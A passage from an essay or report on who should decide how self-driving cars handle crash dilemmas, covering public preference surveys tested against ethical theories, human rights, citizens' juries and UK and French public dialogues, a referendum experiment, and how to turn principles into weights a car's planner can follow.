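|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | For | Against, on a strict reading | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Women over men | Against | Against | Against | Discard |
| Young over old | For | Against | Probably for, if the gap is large | Unresolved |

A preference can also match a theory because both rest on the same factual mistake. Savulescu and colleagues found that people consistently chose to save non-disabled people over disabled people, even when the disability was mild. A utilitarian might agree, assuming that disabled people have worse lives. But many disabled people report being highly satisfied with their lives, and most non-disabled people, including doctors, are poor at predicting how they would feel if they were disabled. The apparent agreement between the public and the utilitarian should be given no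 weight until someone has checked that assumption.

### Human rights as a tie-breaker

Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, accept CREP but add human rights as a tie-breaker for unclear cases such as age. As Hölzer explains, survey results on age conflict, and Kantians and utilitarians also disagree about it, so Paulo and Kirchmair turn to the human right to equality, which includes a right not to suffer discrimination. They conclude that the car should ignore age because most jurisdictions ban age discrimination.

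They chose human rights because these express a long-standing international agreement on basic values that societies reached after long struggles. If the evidence on public preferences comes from only one region, they would use that region's human rights. Hölzer likes the proposal but doubts that human rights are as universal in practice as it suggests, since countries that have ratified the same treaties interpret and apply them differently.

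More recent evidence makes age a harder case. In the 2025 study by Paulo and colleagues, most answers favoured saving the child even though an impartial rule was available. If a larger survey confirmed this, most of the public and two of the three theories would support saving the young. Human rights would then have to act as a veto instead of a tie-breaker, ruling out a preference however much support it has. That may be the better role for them anyway, because if using age violates somebody's rights, it does so whether or not philosophers are evenly divided about it.

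Treating human rights as a veto also helps with Hölzer's main objection. Hölzer points out that Kantians already reject discrimination because people have equal dignity, and the human right to equality may be the same reason in legal form, so counting both could count one argument twice. This is a serious problem if human rights are supposed to supply new evidence about what is right. It is less serious if they limit what a state may do, because a limit need not add anything to the moral argument. But the state then needs to show that the limit applies.

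Human rights law does not clearly forbid choosing whom to save by age. The European Convention on Human Rights bans discrimination on grounds such as sex, race and colour "or other status", but does not name age. Laws often treat people differently by age, for example by setting a minimum driving age, and courts accept many such differences if there is a good reason for them. A supporter of saving the child would say that the child's longer future is a good reason. The German and EU bans settle the question where they apply, but a country without such a ban could not take the answer directly from a human rights treaty.

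A ban on using a characteristic can also lead people to use a substitute for it. During the pandemic, many people in Britain believed an age limit for ventilators would be unlawful, although others disputed this. Doctors instead used "frailty", which Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, describes as a stand-in for the chance of survival and the length and quality of life afterwards. An engineer could similarly get round a ban on using age by having the car protect the shortest person.

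Human rights do not always determine a single answer, either. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that the state's duty to protect life, which the European Court of Human Rights recognises, might require a car to save one of two people if both would otherwise die. That duty would rule out staying on course and killing both the mother and the child, but not determine which of them to save. If the car could save three people only by hitting a bystander, the three and the bystander could all appeal to the right to life. Hölzer similarly argues that the tie-breaker can exclude bad policies and still leave several acceptable ones.

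### Letting the public break the tie

In Behavioral Scientist, the Moral Machine team suggests a different tie-breaker: when experts cannot agree, they could use the public's preferences to choose between the remaining options. The team's example is the German Ethics Commission's pair of rules on reducing injuries and offsetting victims, which the team regards as contradictory. Most people want to save the greater number, so this approach would favor reducing injuries.

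Public opinion and human rights can lead to different decisions when ethical theories conflict. Suppose a commission of one utilitarian and one Kantian is split over whether a self-driving car should consider age. If the commission follows public opinion, the car will probably save the child, but if it follows human rights, as Paulo and Kirchmair propose, the car will ignore age.

When everyone on the panel finds the remaining options acceptable, the public has the better claim to decide between them. For example, ethicists might find that when one person will die either way, a car could fairly either stay on course or choose at random. Nobody's rights would depend on the answer, so popularity is a sensible way to choose. On age, however, the Kantian believes one option is discriminatory. Letting a majority overrule that objection would recreate the danger that Harris warned about, as did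 Savulescu and colleagues. The Moral Machine team accepts that experts may reject a public preference they find problematic, but says they should then explain their decision and prepare for the public's reaction.

This approach also requires asking the public about the point on which the experts disagree. The German Commission's members were divided over whether one person may be sacrificed to save several. Asking only whether it is better to save more lives does not address that question, and in the Swedish survey the answer to it depended heavily on who would have to die.

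### Problems with counting theories

CREP works best when the theories agree, which is when policy-makers need it least. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no "ready recipe" for a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject. A policy based on such a preference might be legitimate, they write, but would have only qualified moral justification. They suggest that policy-makers could give more weight to theories that better reflect the public's views. This would count public opinion twice. If most people want to save the young, their preference would support a policy of doing so directly, and it would also give more weight to utilitarianism, which supports the same policy.

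The choice of theories can also change the result. Nyholm's (2018) overview of the debate also considers virtue ethics, which concerns the character that a person's actions express. A virtue ethicist might care less about whom the car hits than about whether its designers took enough care to avoid the emergency. Harris would presumably want his egalitarian theory included. Savulescu and colleagues chose three theories for reasons of space and say that a full exercise would include more. But a longer list would not solve the problem, because somebody would still have to decide whether two versions of Kantian ethics count as one theory or two.

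It is also doubtful that utilitarianism and contractualism independently support saving the greater number, so the support of "two out of three theories" may amount to a single argument in two forms. A person behind the veil of ignorance who has an equal chance of being anyone will choose the rule that saves the most lives, as a utilitarian would. The agreement comes largely from the assumption of equal chances, which Harsanyi made and Rawls did not. Rawls thought people behind the veil would try to make the worst possible outcome as good as they could. In a dilemma, the worst outcome is death whichever way the car goes, so that aim alone gives no reason to prefer one death to five.

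Good arguments support the preference for saving the greater number, and none of this refutes it. But these points do mean that a regulator should publish those arguments as well as the score.

Hölzer makes a more general objection to Paulo and Kirchmair's version of CREP. In Rawls's method, theories and judgements change in response to each other. Hölzer thinks Paulo and Kirchmair risk merely adding public support to theoretical support, without explaining how to balance them. Savulescu and colleagues could reply that a regulator has to approve cars long before philosophers finish revising their theories. Their own treatment of age also involves some revision, since it narrows a general preference for the young to cases where the age gap is large. But they reached that result by thinking about why age might matter, and the table of theories for and against would not have produced it.

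### Savulescu's later version

In his 2025 article, Savulescu replies to Harris. He agrees that a dilemma calls for persuasive reasons, not just a vote, but argues that theory alone cannot produce a workable policy in a democracy whose citizens value both equality and well-being. He now calls the method Collective Reflective Equilibrium. When a theory conflicts with a public intuition, deliberators may modify either one, which makes the method closer to Rawls's and less open to Hölzer's complaint. However, Savulescu concedes that it is "not exactly clear how we decide which to modify".

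Savulescu returns to age and considers more arguments about it, including Harris's own theory of a "fair innings", by which everyone has an equal claim to life-saving treatment until they reach a threshold of perhaps 70 or 80. On that view, a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old have the same claim, whereas utilitarians and contractualists would save the 20-year-old. Savulescu also considers a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old who would each live for another 20 years, so utilitarians have no reason to prefer either. The public strongly favoured the younger patient in a survey about ventilators, and Savulescu thinks one could defend this by arguing that the younger person has had less life so far.

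Another argument is that death is worst for people who have invested heavily in plans they have not yet carried out. This would give most weight to people in their thirties and forties, and less to small children. Yet babies and small children were among the characters that Moral Machine users saved most often. Public preferences would therefore conflict with this argument in a crash involving a baby and a 35-year-old, even though both seem to support "saving the young". A regulator who recorded only that a theory favours the young would miss this conflict.

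Savulescu leaves the matter open. He notes that some East Asian societies have no preference for saving the young, and that Harris might find other theories to support his view. He also says it is unclear where the method will lead.

He also proposes setting out the relevant values as a decision tree, so that critics can see which step they reject. He and Dominic Wilkinson drew one up for allocating ventilators. Its compulsory first step was to save the greatest number, by giving priority to patients who were more likely to survive and would need the machine for less time. Optional later steps could include a lottery or some weight for age. This format would suit a regulator of self-driving cars, who also has to rank several values. But the ventilator example does not test the whole method, because Savulescu says he and his colleagues surveyed the public extensively without trying to reconcile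 the results with ethical theories.

### Reasons that everyone can accept

Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, draw on another of Rawls's ideas. Citizens of a free society will always hold reasonable but incompatible religions and philosophies. Self-driving cars put people's lives at risk, so the state needs to justify its rules for these cars to everyone, which it cannot do with an argument that only utilitarians or only Kantians accept. It should start from moral commitments that all reasonable citizens share, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus, and work out which rule fits those commitments best.

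Brändle and Schmidt present their approach as a middle way between Himmelreich, who wants a political compromise, and Keeling, who replies that an immoral rule does not become acceptable just because people have agreed to it. On their view, moral justification and public acceptance are parts of the same process, because the justification for a rule may use only premises that the public already accepts.

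CREP and public reason can treat the same argument differently. A utilitarian might say that the car should save a child because the child has more happiness ahead. In CREP, this counts as support from one theory, but under public reason it counts only if non-utilitarians can also accept its premise. The claim that nobody's life is worth less because of their age might meet this condition more easily, at least in a country whose laws already reflect it. But someone who wants to save the child could also appeal to a widely shared idea, such as that everyone should have the chance of a full life. Under public reason, the two sides would still have to argue about which idea matters more.

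Testing public preferences against ethical theories may be more useful for preferences about the number of lives saved. The German Ethics Commission's comparison with vaccination is the right kind of argument, because a utilitarian, a Kantian and a religious believer can all see the point of a program that makes everyone safer.

The approach depends on how much a society already agrees on. Brändle and Schmidt distinguish societies with a substantial overlapping consensus from those with little or none, and accept that the justified rules may differ between them. They also think citizens should debate whether to allow self-driving cars at all, and that the answer may depend partly on whether anyone can find justifiable rules for them. In cities that already have robotaxis, the debate is now about whether to keep allowing them.

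Even a rule that everyone thinks morally right may not belong in the law. An essay in Communications of the ACM points out that if everyone agreed that eating meat was wrong, a society would still have to decide how to regulate it, because people should be free to make some choices for themselves. Similarly, citizens might agree that a lone passenger ought to die to save five pedestrians and still object to a law that forces the passenger to. Without such a law, though, the manufacturer would usually decide, rather than the passenger.

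## Letting citizens deliberate before a rule is made

CREP relies mainly on ethicists and officials to test public preferences, but citizens can do some of that testing themselves. In Britain, France and several other countries, groups of ordinary people have met for between three hours and three days to discuss self-driving vehicles. They heard evidence, argued with each other and sometimes changed their minds, though few spent long discussing whom a car should hit.

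### How a citizens' jury works

A citizens' jury usually has one or two dozen members, and a citizens' assembly has 50 or more. Both follow roughly the same steps:

1. Organisers invite people at random, then draw lots among those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, gender, education and so on.
2. Members hear from experts and campaigners who disagree with each other, and question them.
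3. They discuss the evidence in small groups. A neutral facilitator makes sure that everyone gets to speak.
4. They vote on recommendations and give their reasons.
5. The body that commissioned the jury replies in public, and explains any recommendation it rejects.

A survey can show that 59% of people want a car to save a child over an elderly person, but jurors would have to explain their preferences to each other, perhaps with an 80-year-old among them. An engineer could explain how often a car's cameras mistake a short adult for a child, and some jurors might then change their minds. Their reasons would help a legislator defend the rule to people who dislike it.

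The main drawback is the small number of participants. In a group of 15, each person is nearly 7% of the vote, so a split of nine to six is almost no evidence of what the country thinks. People willing to give up a weekend for the subject may also be unusually interested in it, even if organisers draw lots among them. A jury that has done its work well no longer resembles the public, because its members know more. Its conclusions suggest what people would think if they had the same time and information, but everyone else has had neither and may still reject the result.

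None of the exercises on self-driving vehicles seems to have included all five steps. At least two did not choose participants by lot, and none seems to have required officials to answer each recommendation.

### The Ethical Roads workshops

The exercise that came closest to discussing dilemmas was a British project called Ethical Roads. *Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023) combined an online survey about a self-driving bus with two three-hour workshops in London. The survey produced 1,502 usable responses, mostly from people who found it through Facebook. Fifteen people came to the workshops, and another nine accepted but did not turn up.

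In one exercise, participants imagined standing on a crowded bus that brakes hard to avoid an elderly pedestrian, throwing the passengers off balance. Some said they would accept injuries on board to protect the pedestrian. One participant later put the safety of people outside the bus first because they "haven't chosen to participate in the risk". The German Ethics Commission gave a similar reason for protecting uninvolved people.

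The facilitators then replaced the pedestrian with a dog and added a moped following too closely behind the bus. One participant would rather endanger the moped rider than the dog, because the rider was breaking the rules. Another called people who behave illegally "fair game", while someone in the other workshop wanted the bus to protect "even stupid people who are crossing the road". Surveys had already found that people prefer to save law-abiding pedestrians, and the workshops showed how far a few participants would take that preference. A regulator would want to know this before giving the preference any weight.

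The researchers drew up five "ethical red lines" on which they saw broad agreement:

- Self-driving vehicles should make the roads safer.
- The law should set clear rules for how they operate.
- Saving time or money does not justify a riskier manoeuvre.
- They should protect all road users equally.
- Operators may share data with insurers, the police and similar bodies if they do so openly and respect privacy law.

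These are the researchers' own interpretation of the discussions. The claim about equal protection looks generous after the remarks about the moped rider.

Reed and colleagues were puzzled that survey respondents and workshop participants seemed to disagree about breaking traffic rules. Respondents mostly agreed that the bus should cross a double white line to avoid hitting a pedestrian (an average score of 7.3 out of 10), while workshop participants ranked obeying the rules "at all times" third out of eight priorities. But none of the workshop scenarios involved breaking a rule to avoid hitting somebody. Participants discussed breaking rules to save time, which survey respondents also opposed.

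Survey respondents and members of the second workshop disagreed more clearly about ambulances. Respondents tended to think the bus should break the rules to let one pass, for example by driving through a red light, while most of the workshop's seven members thought it should not. The discussion may have changed their minds, or these seven people may have been unusual. The researchers could have found out by asking them the survey question before and after the discussion.

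At the start and end, participants rated from 1 to 10 how convinced they were that self-driving services would benefit them and their community. The average in the first workshop was 5.9 both times, although two of the eight people raised their score and three lowered theirs. Reporting only the average would have made that discussion seem to have had no effect. In the second workshop, the average rose from 6.7 to 7.3.

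The project's larger aim was to collect material for an ethical goal function, a formula that scores a vehicle's possible actions. The researchers concluded that people held too wide a range of views to agree on one.

### Dialogues for the British government

The British government has held public dialogues on road technology since at least 2018, when Kantar, a research company, carried out the Department for Transport's *Future Roads* (2018). The next year, participants in the Department for Transport's *CAV public acceptability dialogue* met three times: for an introductory evening, a full day that included experience of a vehicle, and a half day on barriers and solutions. ("CAV" stands for connected and automated vehicle.)

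The largest of these exercises was the Department for Transport's *The Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023). It involved 241 people in Alnwick, Manchester and Taunton, who took part in workshops over three weeks in 2022 and rode in self-driving vehicles. Of the participants, 177 represented the general population. The other 64 came from groups whose views the government particularly wanted, such as teenagers, disabled people and people who rarely go online.

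The share of participants who said they knew "a fair amount" about self-driving vehicles rose from 11% to 68%. People who began without a view usually formed a positive one, while those who already had a view tended to keep it, favourable or not. Deliberation therefore seems to have helped undecided people form a view more than it changed opponents' minds. Participants were also more optimistic about technology than the general public from the start, so the government could not assume that everyone would respond as they did.

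The ride made people more comfortable with the vehicles than information alone did. The effect was strongest among women, who had been less comfortable than men before the ride and were about as comfortable after it. But repeated emergency stops and software glitches left some passengers unimpressed.

The most recent exercise dealt directly with the benchmark in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the "careful and competent" human driver. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk discussed what that phrase should mean. Surveys before and after the workshops asked whether it was a reasonable benchmark:

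| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Support for "careful and competent" driving as the benchmark almost doubled, but perhaps mainly because people learned what the organisers meant by the phrase. Many had found it vague until facilitators showed them a graph that placed it well above the average driver, as a "golden standard". People accepted the benchmark only once they understood it that way. The researchers recommend criteria that make it equivalent to the very best drivers. A government that set the standard only slightly above average could not fairly cite the 72.6% figure as support.

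The organisers held separate workshops for drivers and non-drivers. Most drivers thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. Separate groups may have made it easier for non-drivers to speak freely. However, the drivers never heard directly from people who feel unsafe around them, and hearing from those affected is one of the main reasons to deliberate.

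When asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 participants chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world results such as collision figures. Participants did not want companies to set the standard or check their own vehicles.

### Debates in France and elsewhere

Missions Publiques, a French organisation that runs citizens' debates, has worked on a larger scale. Its first debate on driverless vehicles, in January 2018, brought together more than 350 people in five parts of France, according to Forum Vies Mobiles, a think tank supported by the national railway company. The organisation then trained partners abroad to use the same format. Missions Publiques' *Citizens’ debate on driverless vehicles* reports that nearly 700 people took part in Singapore, Europe and North America in June 2019. By November, the total since 2017 had passed 1,200 people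 in 24 cities and territories, according to Missions Publiques (2019). Each debate lasted a day, with six sessions and four information videos.

A standard format makes it possible to compare cities but leaves little time for any one subject. These debates covered the future of transport in general, and the first of the main results from Lille was about what driverless transport would cost individuals and society.

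Greater Manchester's transport authority held a one-day event in October 2019. Involve's *Citizens' Conversation on Driverless Vehicles* describes table discussions with impartial facilitators, after which participants made recommendations to the authority. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre took a less formal approach. Its report *A participatory journey about Connected and Automated Vehicles promises* describes seven focus groups and a "world café" in three EU countries. These discussions covered ethical issues.

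### What participants wanted to discuss

Organisers set the agenda, so the lack of discussion about dilemmas was only partly the participants' choice. But the concerns people raised were consistent. Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of new technology, writes that the British dialogue of 2019 centred on four questions: whether the technology will be safe, whether everyone will have access to it, who will control it, and how to get to a future with self-driving vehicles. In the Great Self-Driving Exploration, people wanted proof of safety, a gradual introduction, affordable fares, access for disabled people and laws on liability. Some also worried about data security. Participants preferred shared vehicles and public transport to private cars.

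Dilemmas came up occasionally. In the 2026 workshops, drivers in Leicester listed managing "moral decisions" among the things a careful and competent vehicle must do. In Ethical Roads, a participant discussing a bus edging into traffic asked whether relying on an algorithm meant "trading lives".

Participants also asked who bears the risk, a question the main surveys of dilemmas had left out. When the Ethical Roads facilitators asked about overall safety, one person did not think it would be acceptable if more children died because the buses were bad at predicting children's behaviour. Another feared a two-tier system in which people who could not afford a safe service had to use a cheaper, more dangerous one. Both raised the same problem as Program B, the invented example in which total deaths fall but passengers get nearly all the benefit.

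A regulator should not conclude that dilemmas are unimportant to the public, because people who are still unsure whether the vehicles work at all will naturally ask about that first. But a jury that spent all its time on brake failures would miss much of what people want the rules to cover.

### Choosing the question and the date

The question organisers ask a jury can limit its answers. If they ask how self-driving vehicles should be introduced, jurors can't easily reply that they shouldn't be. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed people want the vehicles. One of their participants gave the lowest possible score at the start and the end, and wanted the council to spend the money on other transport.

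A question can also be too broad. Jurors could easily agree that "all road users should be protected equally" without settling whether a bus should brake so hard that standing passengers fall over. A jury would help a regulator more by answering questions that experts have been unable to resolve, such as whether a car may hit one person who was safe in order to miss three others, or how much extra risk a cyclist should bear so that the car can keep further away from a truck. An engineer would need to supply realistic probabilities for both.

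One good reason to hold the discussion early is that citizens can speak before the system exists. Forum Vies Mobiles makes this argument, and asks whether societies would have made the same choices about ordinary cars if they had known the consequences. But people find it hard to judge a technology they cannot picture. In the Great Self-Driving Exploration, participants in the town and the rural area thought the vehicles would suit cities better, while those in Manchester thought they would suit towns and the countryside.

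If citizens deliberate too late, officials have already made the main decisions. The 84 participants in the most recent workshops were asked about a benchmark that parliament had written into law in 2024. They could influence how the government interpreted it and ask for more than the legal minimum, but they could not replace the benchmark. One solution is to convene a citizens' jury before the law is passed and bring some of its members back after the vehicles have been in service for a year or two. Participants in 2026 said that their demands for evidence would probably change as the vehicles became familiar.

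### Who provides the evidence

In the Great Self-Driving Exploration, the most influential piece of information was the high percentage of collisions involving human error. After hearing it in an expert's video, participants generally assumed that self-driving vehicles could make roads safer. The statistic does not establish this, because a vehicle that avoids human mistakes can make its own, as a critic could have quickly pointed out. The assumption may well be right, though, and Waymo's results support it.

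Companies with a commercial interest have often helped run these exercises. Aurrigo, which makes self-driving vehicles, was a partner in the Great Self-Driving Exploration and supplied the shuttles and pods. The partners in the French debate included Airbus, the insurer Allianz and the transport operator Keolis, according to Forum Vies Mobiles. Ethical Roads had charitable funding, but its partners included the technology company Humanising Autonomy, which used its commentary in the final report to call its own approach safer and more trustworthy than the alternatives.

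People could not have tried the vehicles without a manufacturer, and the results still have some value despite the involvement of commercial partners. But participants may hear the case for the technology from people who know it well and have to think of the objections themselves. Organisers can reduce this risk by having critics help choose the evidence and by publishing everything participants saw.

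The government can be a promoter too. One stated aim of the Department for Transport's project was to gather evidence for measures that would enable the "successful introduction and acceptance" of self-driving vehicles. The government also planned to use the results in a strategy for adopting the vehicles, according to Future Transport-News' *New research published into public perception of self-driving vehicles*. When an organiser hopes to increase acceptance, a rise may mean that people weighed the evidence and were convinced, or only that the presentation was persuasive.

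### Whether officials have to answer

Stilgoe argues that policy-makers should treat public deliberation as neither an endorsement nor a veto. A few dozen unelected people should not be able to overrule parliament. But if officials can ignore the recommendations without saying so, participants have given up their time for nothing, and the government can still claim to have consulted the public.

The 2026 workshops have the clearest link to a policy. In June, the government published draft safety principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which cites the research and defines careful and competent driving through behaviours such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. Workshop participants had described it the same way, but so had most respondents to an earlier call for evidence, so the workshops may only have confirmed what officials would have decided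 anyway.

Some participants wanted a standard higher than "careful and competent". The draft does not adopt one. Its stated reasons are that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, that international rules use the same benchmark, and that stricter requirements could delay the safety benefits. People can disagree with them, but at least the reasons are public. The consultation on the ten draft principles closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

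The government has been less responsive to participants' views on what the vehicles should be for. Over three weeks, participants in the Great Self-Driving Exploration consistently put shared and public transport ahead of private cars. The Department for Transport's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) presents the new rules as a way to let people "own and use" self-driving vehicles, although the rules do not prevent self-driving bus services.

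No exercise on self-driving vehicles seems to have come with a firm promise to act on the results, so the best-known broken promise comes from climate policy. President Macron promised to pass on "without filter" the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose 150 members were chosen by lot. He then rejected some of them, and the government weakened others. Many members felt betrayed. A government could keep a smaller promise, such as answering each proposal within six months.

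### A referendum or a government decision

A government could also put the matter to a popular vote or decide for itself. In *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, Hiroshima University economists Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021) tested how people respond to these two approaches, using an experiment with 563 participants in Japan, the United States, Bolivia and India.

The researchers divided participants at random into three groups. One group voted in a mock referendum on whether self-driving cars should be allowed to make ethical decisions, and was always told afterward that the proposal had passed. A second group read that the government had already allowed this, then said whether they accepted the decision. The control group read about neither. Everyone then saw 15 crashes in which a self-driving car hit one set of people to save another, and rated each of the car's decisions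 from one to five stars.

Across all four countries, neither route made a clear difference. The researchers then separated the countries they classed as having good political institutions (Japan and the United States) from those they classed as having bad ones (Bolivia and India). The table shows the change in the average rating compared with the control group.

| | After a mock referendum | After a government decision |
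|---|---|---|
| Japan and the United States | +0.28 stars | +0.05 stars |
| Bolivia and India | −0.22 stars | −0.15 stars |

In Japan and the United States, people rated the car's decisions more favourably after a vote, while the effect of a government decision was too small to distinguish from chance. In Bolivia and India, ratings fell in either case, slightly more after the vote. The researchers suggest that trust in government may explain the difference. Where people distrust the government, a referendum may just remind them of their distrust.

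The results for opponents matter most for legitimacy, because opponents have to live with a rule they did not want. In Japan and the United States, people who voted against the proposal and lost rated the car's decisions 0.17 stars higher than the control group did. Opponents who had no vote gave lower ratings than the control group, but the difference was clear only among people under 30, where it was 0.41 stars. Having a vote may have made losing easier to accept.

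This is weak evidence for holding a referendum. With only two countries in each category, the results could reflect almost any other difference between the countries. The participants in Bolivia and Japan were university students, while those in India and the United States were paid online workers. The figures for opponents also leave out nearly a third of the sample, mostly people who did not clearly object when a car hit three people to save one or two. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko treated those answers as a sign of carelessness, but some of these people may have sincerely believed that the choice should not depend on how many people are saved.

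People also voted in the mock referendum without hearing evidence or discussing the question with anyone. They were asked whether cars should make ethical decisions at all, so an engineer could not use the result to decide what a car should do. A jury could draft a rule first, and the public could then vote on it. Nobody has tried this for self-driving cars, but Ireland did something similar on abortion. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitution, and in 2018 voters approved the change by about two to one.

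Researchers could test the idea cheaply by repeating the Hiroshima experiment with a fourth group, whose members would read that a citizens' jury had heard the evidence and recommended the rule. If opponents of the rule in that group rated the car's decisions as favourably as those who had voted and lost, a government might gain much of the legitimacy of a referendum without holding one.

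## Writing a rule that a car can follow

A parliament or a citizens' jury might agree that self-driving cars should ignore gender, reduce harm and share risk fairly. Before engineers can program these principles, they need to turn each one into an instruction that a computer can carry out, and the regulator needs a test of whether the car followed it. The table gives a possible instruction and test for three principles.

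| Principle | Instruction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore gender | Leave gender out of every calculation | Repeat a simulated crash with only the pedestrian's gender changed. The car should take the same path. |
| Do not put passengers first | Give equal weight to equal risks inside and outside the car | On each possible path, swap the passenger's risk with the cyclist's. The car should take the same path. |
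| Share safety gains fairly | Cut deaths by at least half in every group of road users | Compare the fleet's record with that of human drivers, group by group. |

A ban on using age is harder to test than a ban on using gender. A crash is more likely to kill a child than an adult, so a car that never estimates anyone's age may still steer away from a child because it predicts a worse injury. But Hölzer points out that sensors have more trouble detecting small people, and that software may detect a group poorly if few of its members appear in the training data. A company could therefore obey a ban on using age and still sell a car that hits children more often. Engineers can reduce some of these differences but not remove them, so Hölzer wants policy-makers to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable. Current cars also cannot always count the people ahead correctly, so they may fail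 to follow a rule about saving the greater number.

### Why "minimise harm" is incomplete

Suppose a cyclist wobbles in front of a self-driving car. If the car brakes sharply, there is a 10% chance that the vehicle behind will bump into it and give the passenger a minor neck injury. If it steers past, there is a 0.1% chance that it will kill the cyclist. Which option does less harm depends on how many minor injuries are as bad as one death. The table shows the expected harm of each option, measured in minor injuries.

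| One death counts as | Brake | Steer past | Less harmful option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minor injuries | 0.10 | 0.05 | Steer past |
| 100 minor injuries | 0.10 | 0.10 | Tie |
| 1,000 minor injuries | 0.10 | 1.00 | Brake |

In the first row, the car would brake if it estimated the risk to the cyclist at 0.3% instead of 0.1%, and it may easily misjudge such a rare event by that much. It would also brake if harm to a cyclist counted three times as much as harm to a passenger. An instruction to minimise harm therefore leaves out a scale of injury, a way of estimating probabilities and a weight for each group of road users.

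### Regulation that speaks to code

If the law does not supply these values, the manufacturer has to. Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair (2025) object to this in *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans*. They describe three traffic scenarios in which ethical, legal and practical demands conflict, and analyse what German and EU law would require of the car in each. They find the rules incomplete and very vague. Lawmakers wrote them in abstract language for human readers, while a car needs precise logic and numbers. The rules also do not account for a car's imperfect perception of its surroundings or the uncertainty of its predictions.

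Somebody has to translate the legal language into code, and there are so many ways to do it that, in their view, the rules "fail to guide or limit automated vehicle behavior in any meaningful way". They conclude that the state is leaving decisions about public safety to private companies.

That verdict is a little too harsh, because a manufacturer that programmed its cars to spare men would clearly break the German ban on weighting personal characteristics. But it is fair for most other choices. For example, almost any gap between a car and a cyclist could satisfy the EU's requirement to keep "appropriate distances" from other road users.

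More precise rules also have drawbacks. A law that fixed the gap at 1.5 metres would be easy to check, but 1.5 metres may be more than enough at 15 km/h and too little at 60. Hölzer, Paulo and Kirchmair want requirements clear enough to restrain companies' self-interest but loose enough for engineers to find the best technical solution. The law could do this by setting a maximum risk, such as a certain number of injured cyclists per million overtakings, and letting engineers work out the speed and distance that keep the risk below that limit. The regulator could then check their estimates against simulations and crash records.

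Traffic law is also hard to turn into code because its rules have exceptions. A driver may need to cross a solid line to give a cyclist enough room. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for encoding the law, concludes that cars must balance competing priorities and justify necessary departures from the rules. It also warns that prediction software usually assumes that other people will obey the law, which leaves a car unprepared for a driver who runs a stop sign.

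### Weighing passengers against cyclists

The invented figures from Awad and colleagues show how much can depend on one of the missing numbers. Conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists, Program A kills 15 and 5, and Program B kills 1 and 19. Let *w* be the weight of a cyclist's death compared with a passenger's. Each program's score is the number of passenger deaths plus *w* times the number of cyclist deaths, and the lower score is better:

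- Program A scores 15 + 5*w*.
- Program B scores 1 + 19*w*.

The scores are equal when 15 + 5*w* = 1 + 19*w*, which gives *w* = 1. Program A is better if *w* is above 1, and Program B is better if it is below 1.

| Weight of a cyclist's death (*w*) | Program A | Program B | Better program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 10.5 | B |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | Tie |
| 2 | 25 | 39 | A |

Most people would say that a cyclist's life and a passenger's life count equally, but that is the one weighting at which the two programs tie under the formula, so another principle is needed to choose between them. Program A cuts deaths by at least three quarters in both groups, while Program B barely helps cyclists. Anyone who wants both groups to benefit should choose A, which results in no more deaths in total than B.

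The choice is harder if the fairer program leads to more deaths in total. Suppose that under a third program, C, 4 passengers and 14 cyclists die, for a total of 18, two fewer than under A. But C cuts passenger deaths by 95% and cyclist deaths by only 30%. Its score is 4 + 14*w*, which is better than A's unless *w* is above about 1.22. Choosing A over C would save nine cyclists, but eleven more passengers would die.

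Engineers cannot calculate whether that is worth it, so this choice is left to the public. One way to express the answer is to give cyclists' deaths a weight above 1. Supporters could argue that passengers, unlike cyclists, have accepted some risk, but such a weight looks like a claim that cyclists' lives are worth more. The alternative is to minimise total deaths on the condition that each group gets a minimum gain, such as a fall in deaths of at least half. Only Program A meets that condition. If the minimum were 25%, Program C would also qualify, and would be chosen because it causes fewer deaths. A minimum gain is probably easier to defend in public, but it can lead to just as many deaths as a weight, and people should know that before they choose it.

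Comparing percentages also uses today's roads as the baseline. Cyclists make up 20% of the deaths in crashes involving conventional cars and 25% under Program A. Someone who thinks current roads are already unfair to cyclists might want cyclists to gain more than passengers.

Engineers have already built planners that account for who bears the risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes one that combines five principles: minimising total risk, giving priority to the person who is worst off, treating people equally, considering who is responsible for the danger, and setting a maximum acceptable risk. The researchers tested it in simulated traffic, and it exposed cyclists and other vulnerable road users to less risk than a "selfish" algorithm did, according to *Autonomous driving: new algorithm distributes risk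 fairly*, an article by the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich. A computer can therefore apply such principles, but somebody still has to decide how much each one counts when they conflict.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a more recent planner that can switch between minimising the risk to the car and minimising it from any other road user's perspective. A regulator could use a planner like this to replay the same overtaking manoeuvre from the cyclist's perspective and see how much safer the cyclist could have been.

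### Taking the weights from a survey

Researchers can also estimate the weights from people's choices. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that did this in the Netherlands. The result is an ethical goal function, the kind of scoring formula that the Ethical Roads researchers doubted people could agree on. In the simplest form of the function, the car scores each action on every ethical criterion, multiplies each score by that criterion's weight, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total.

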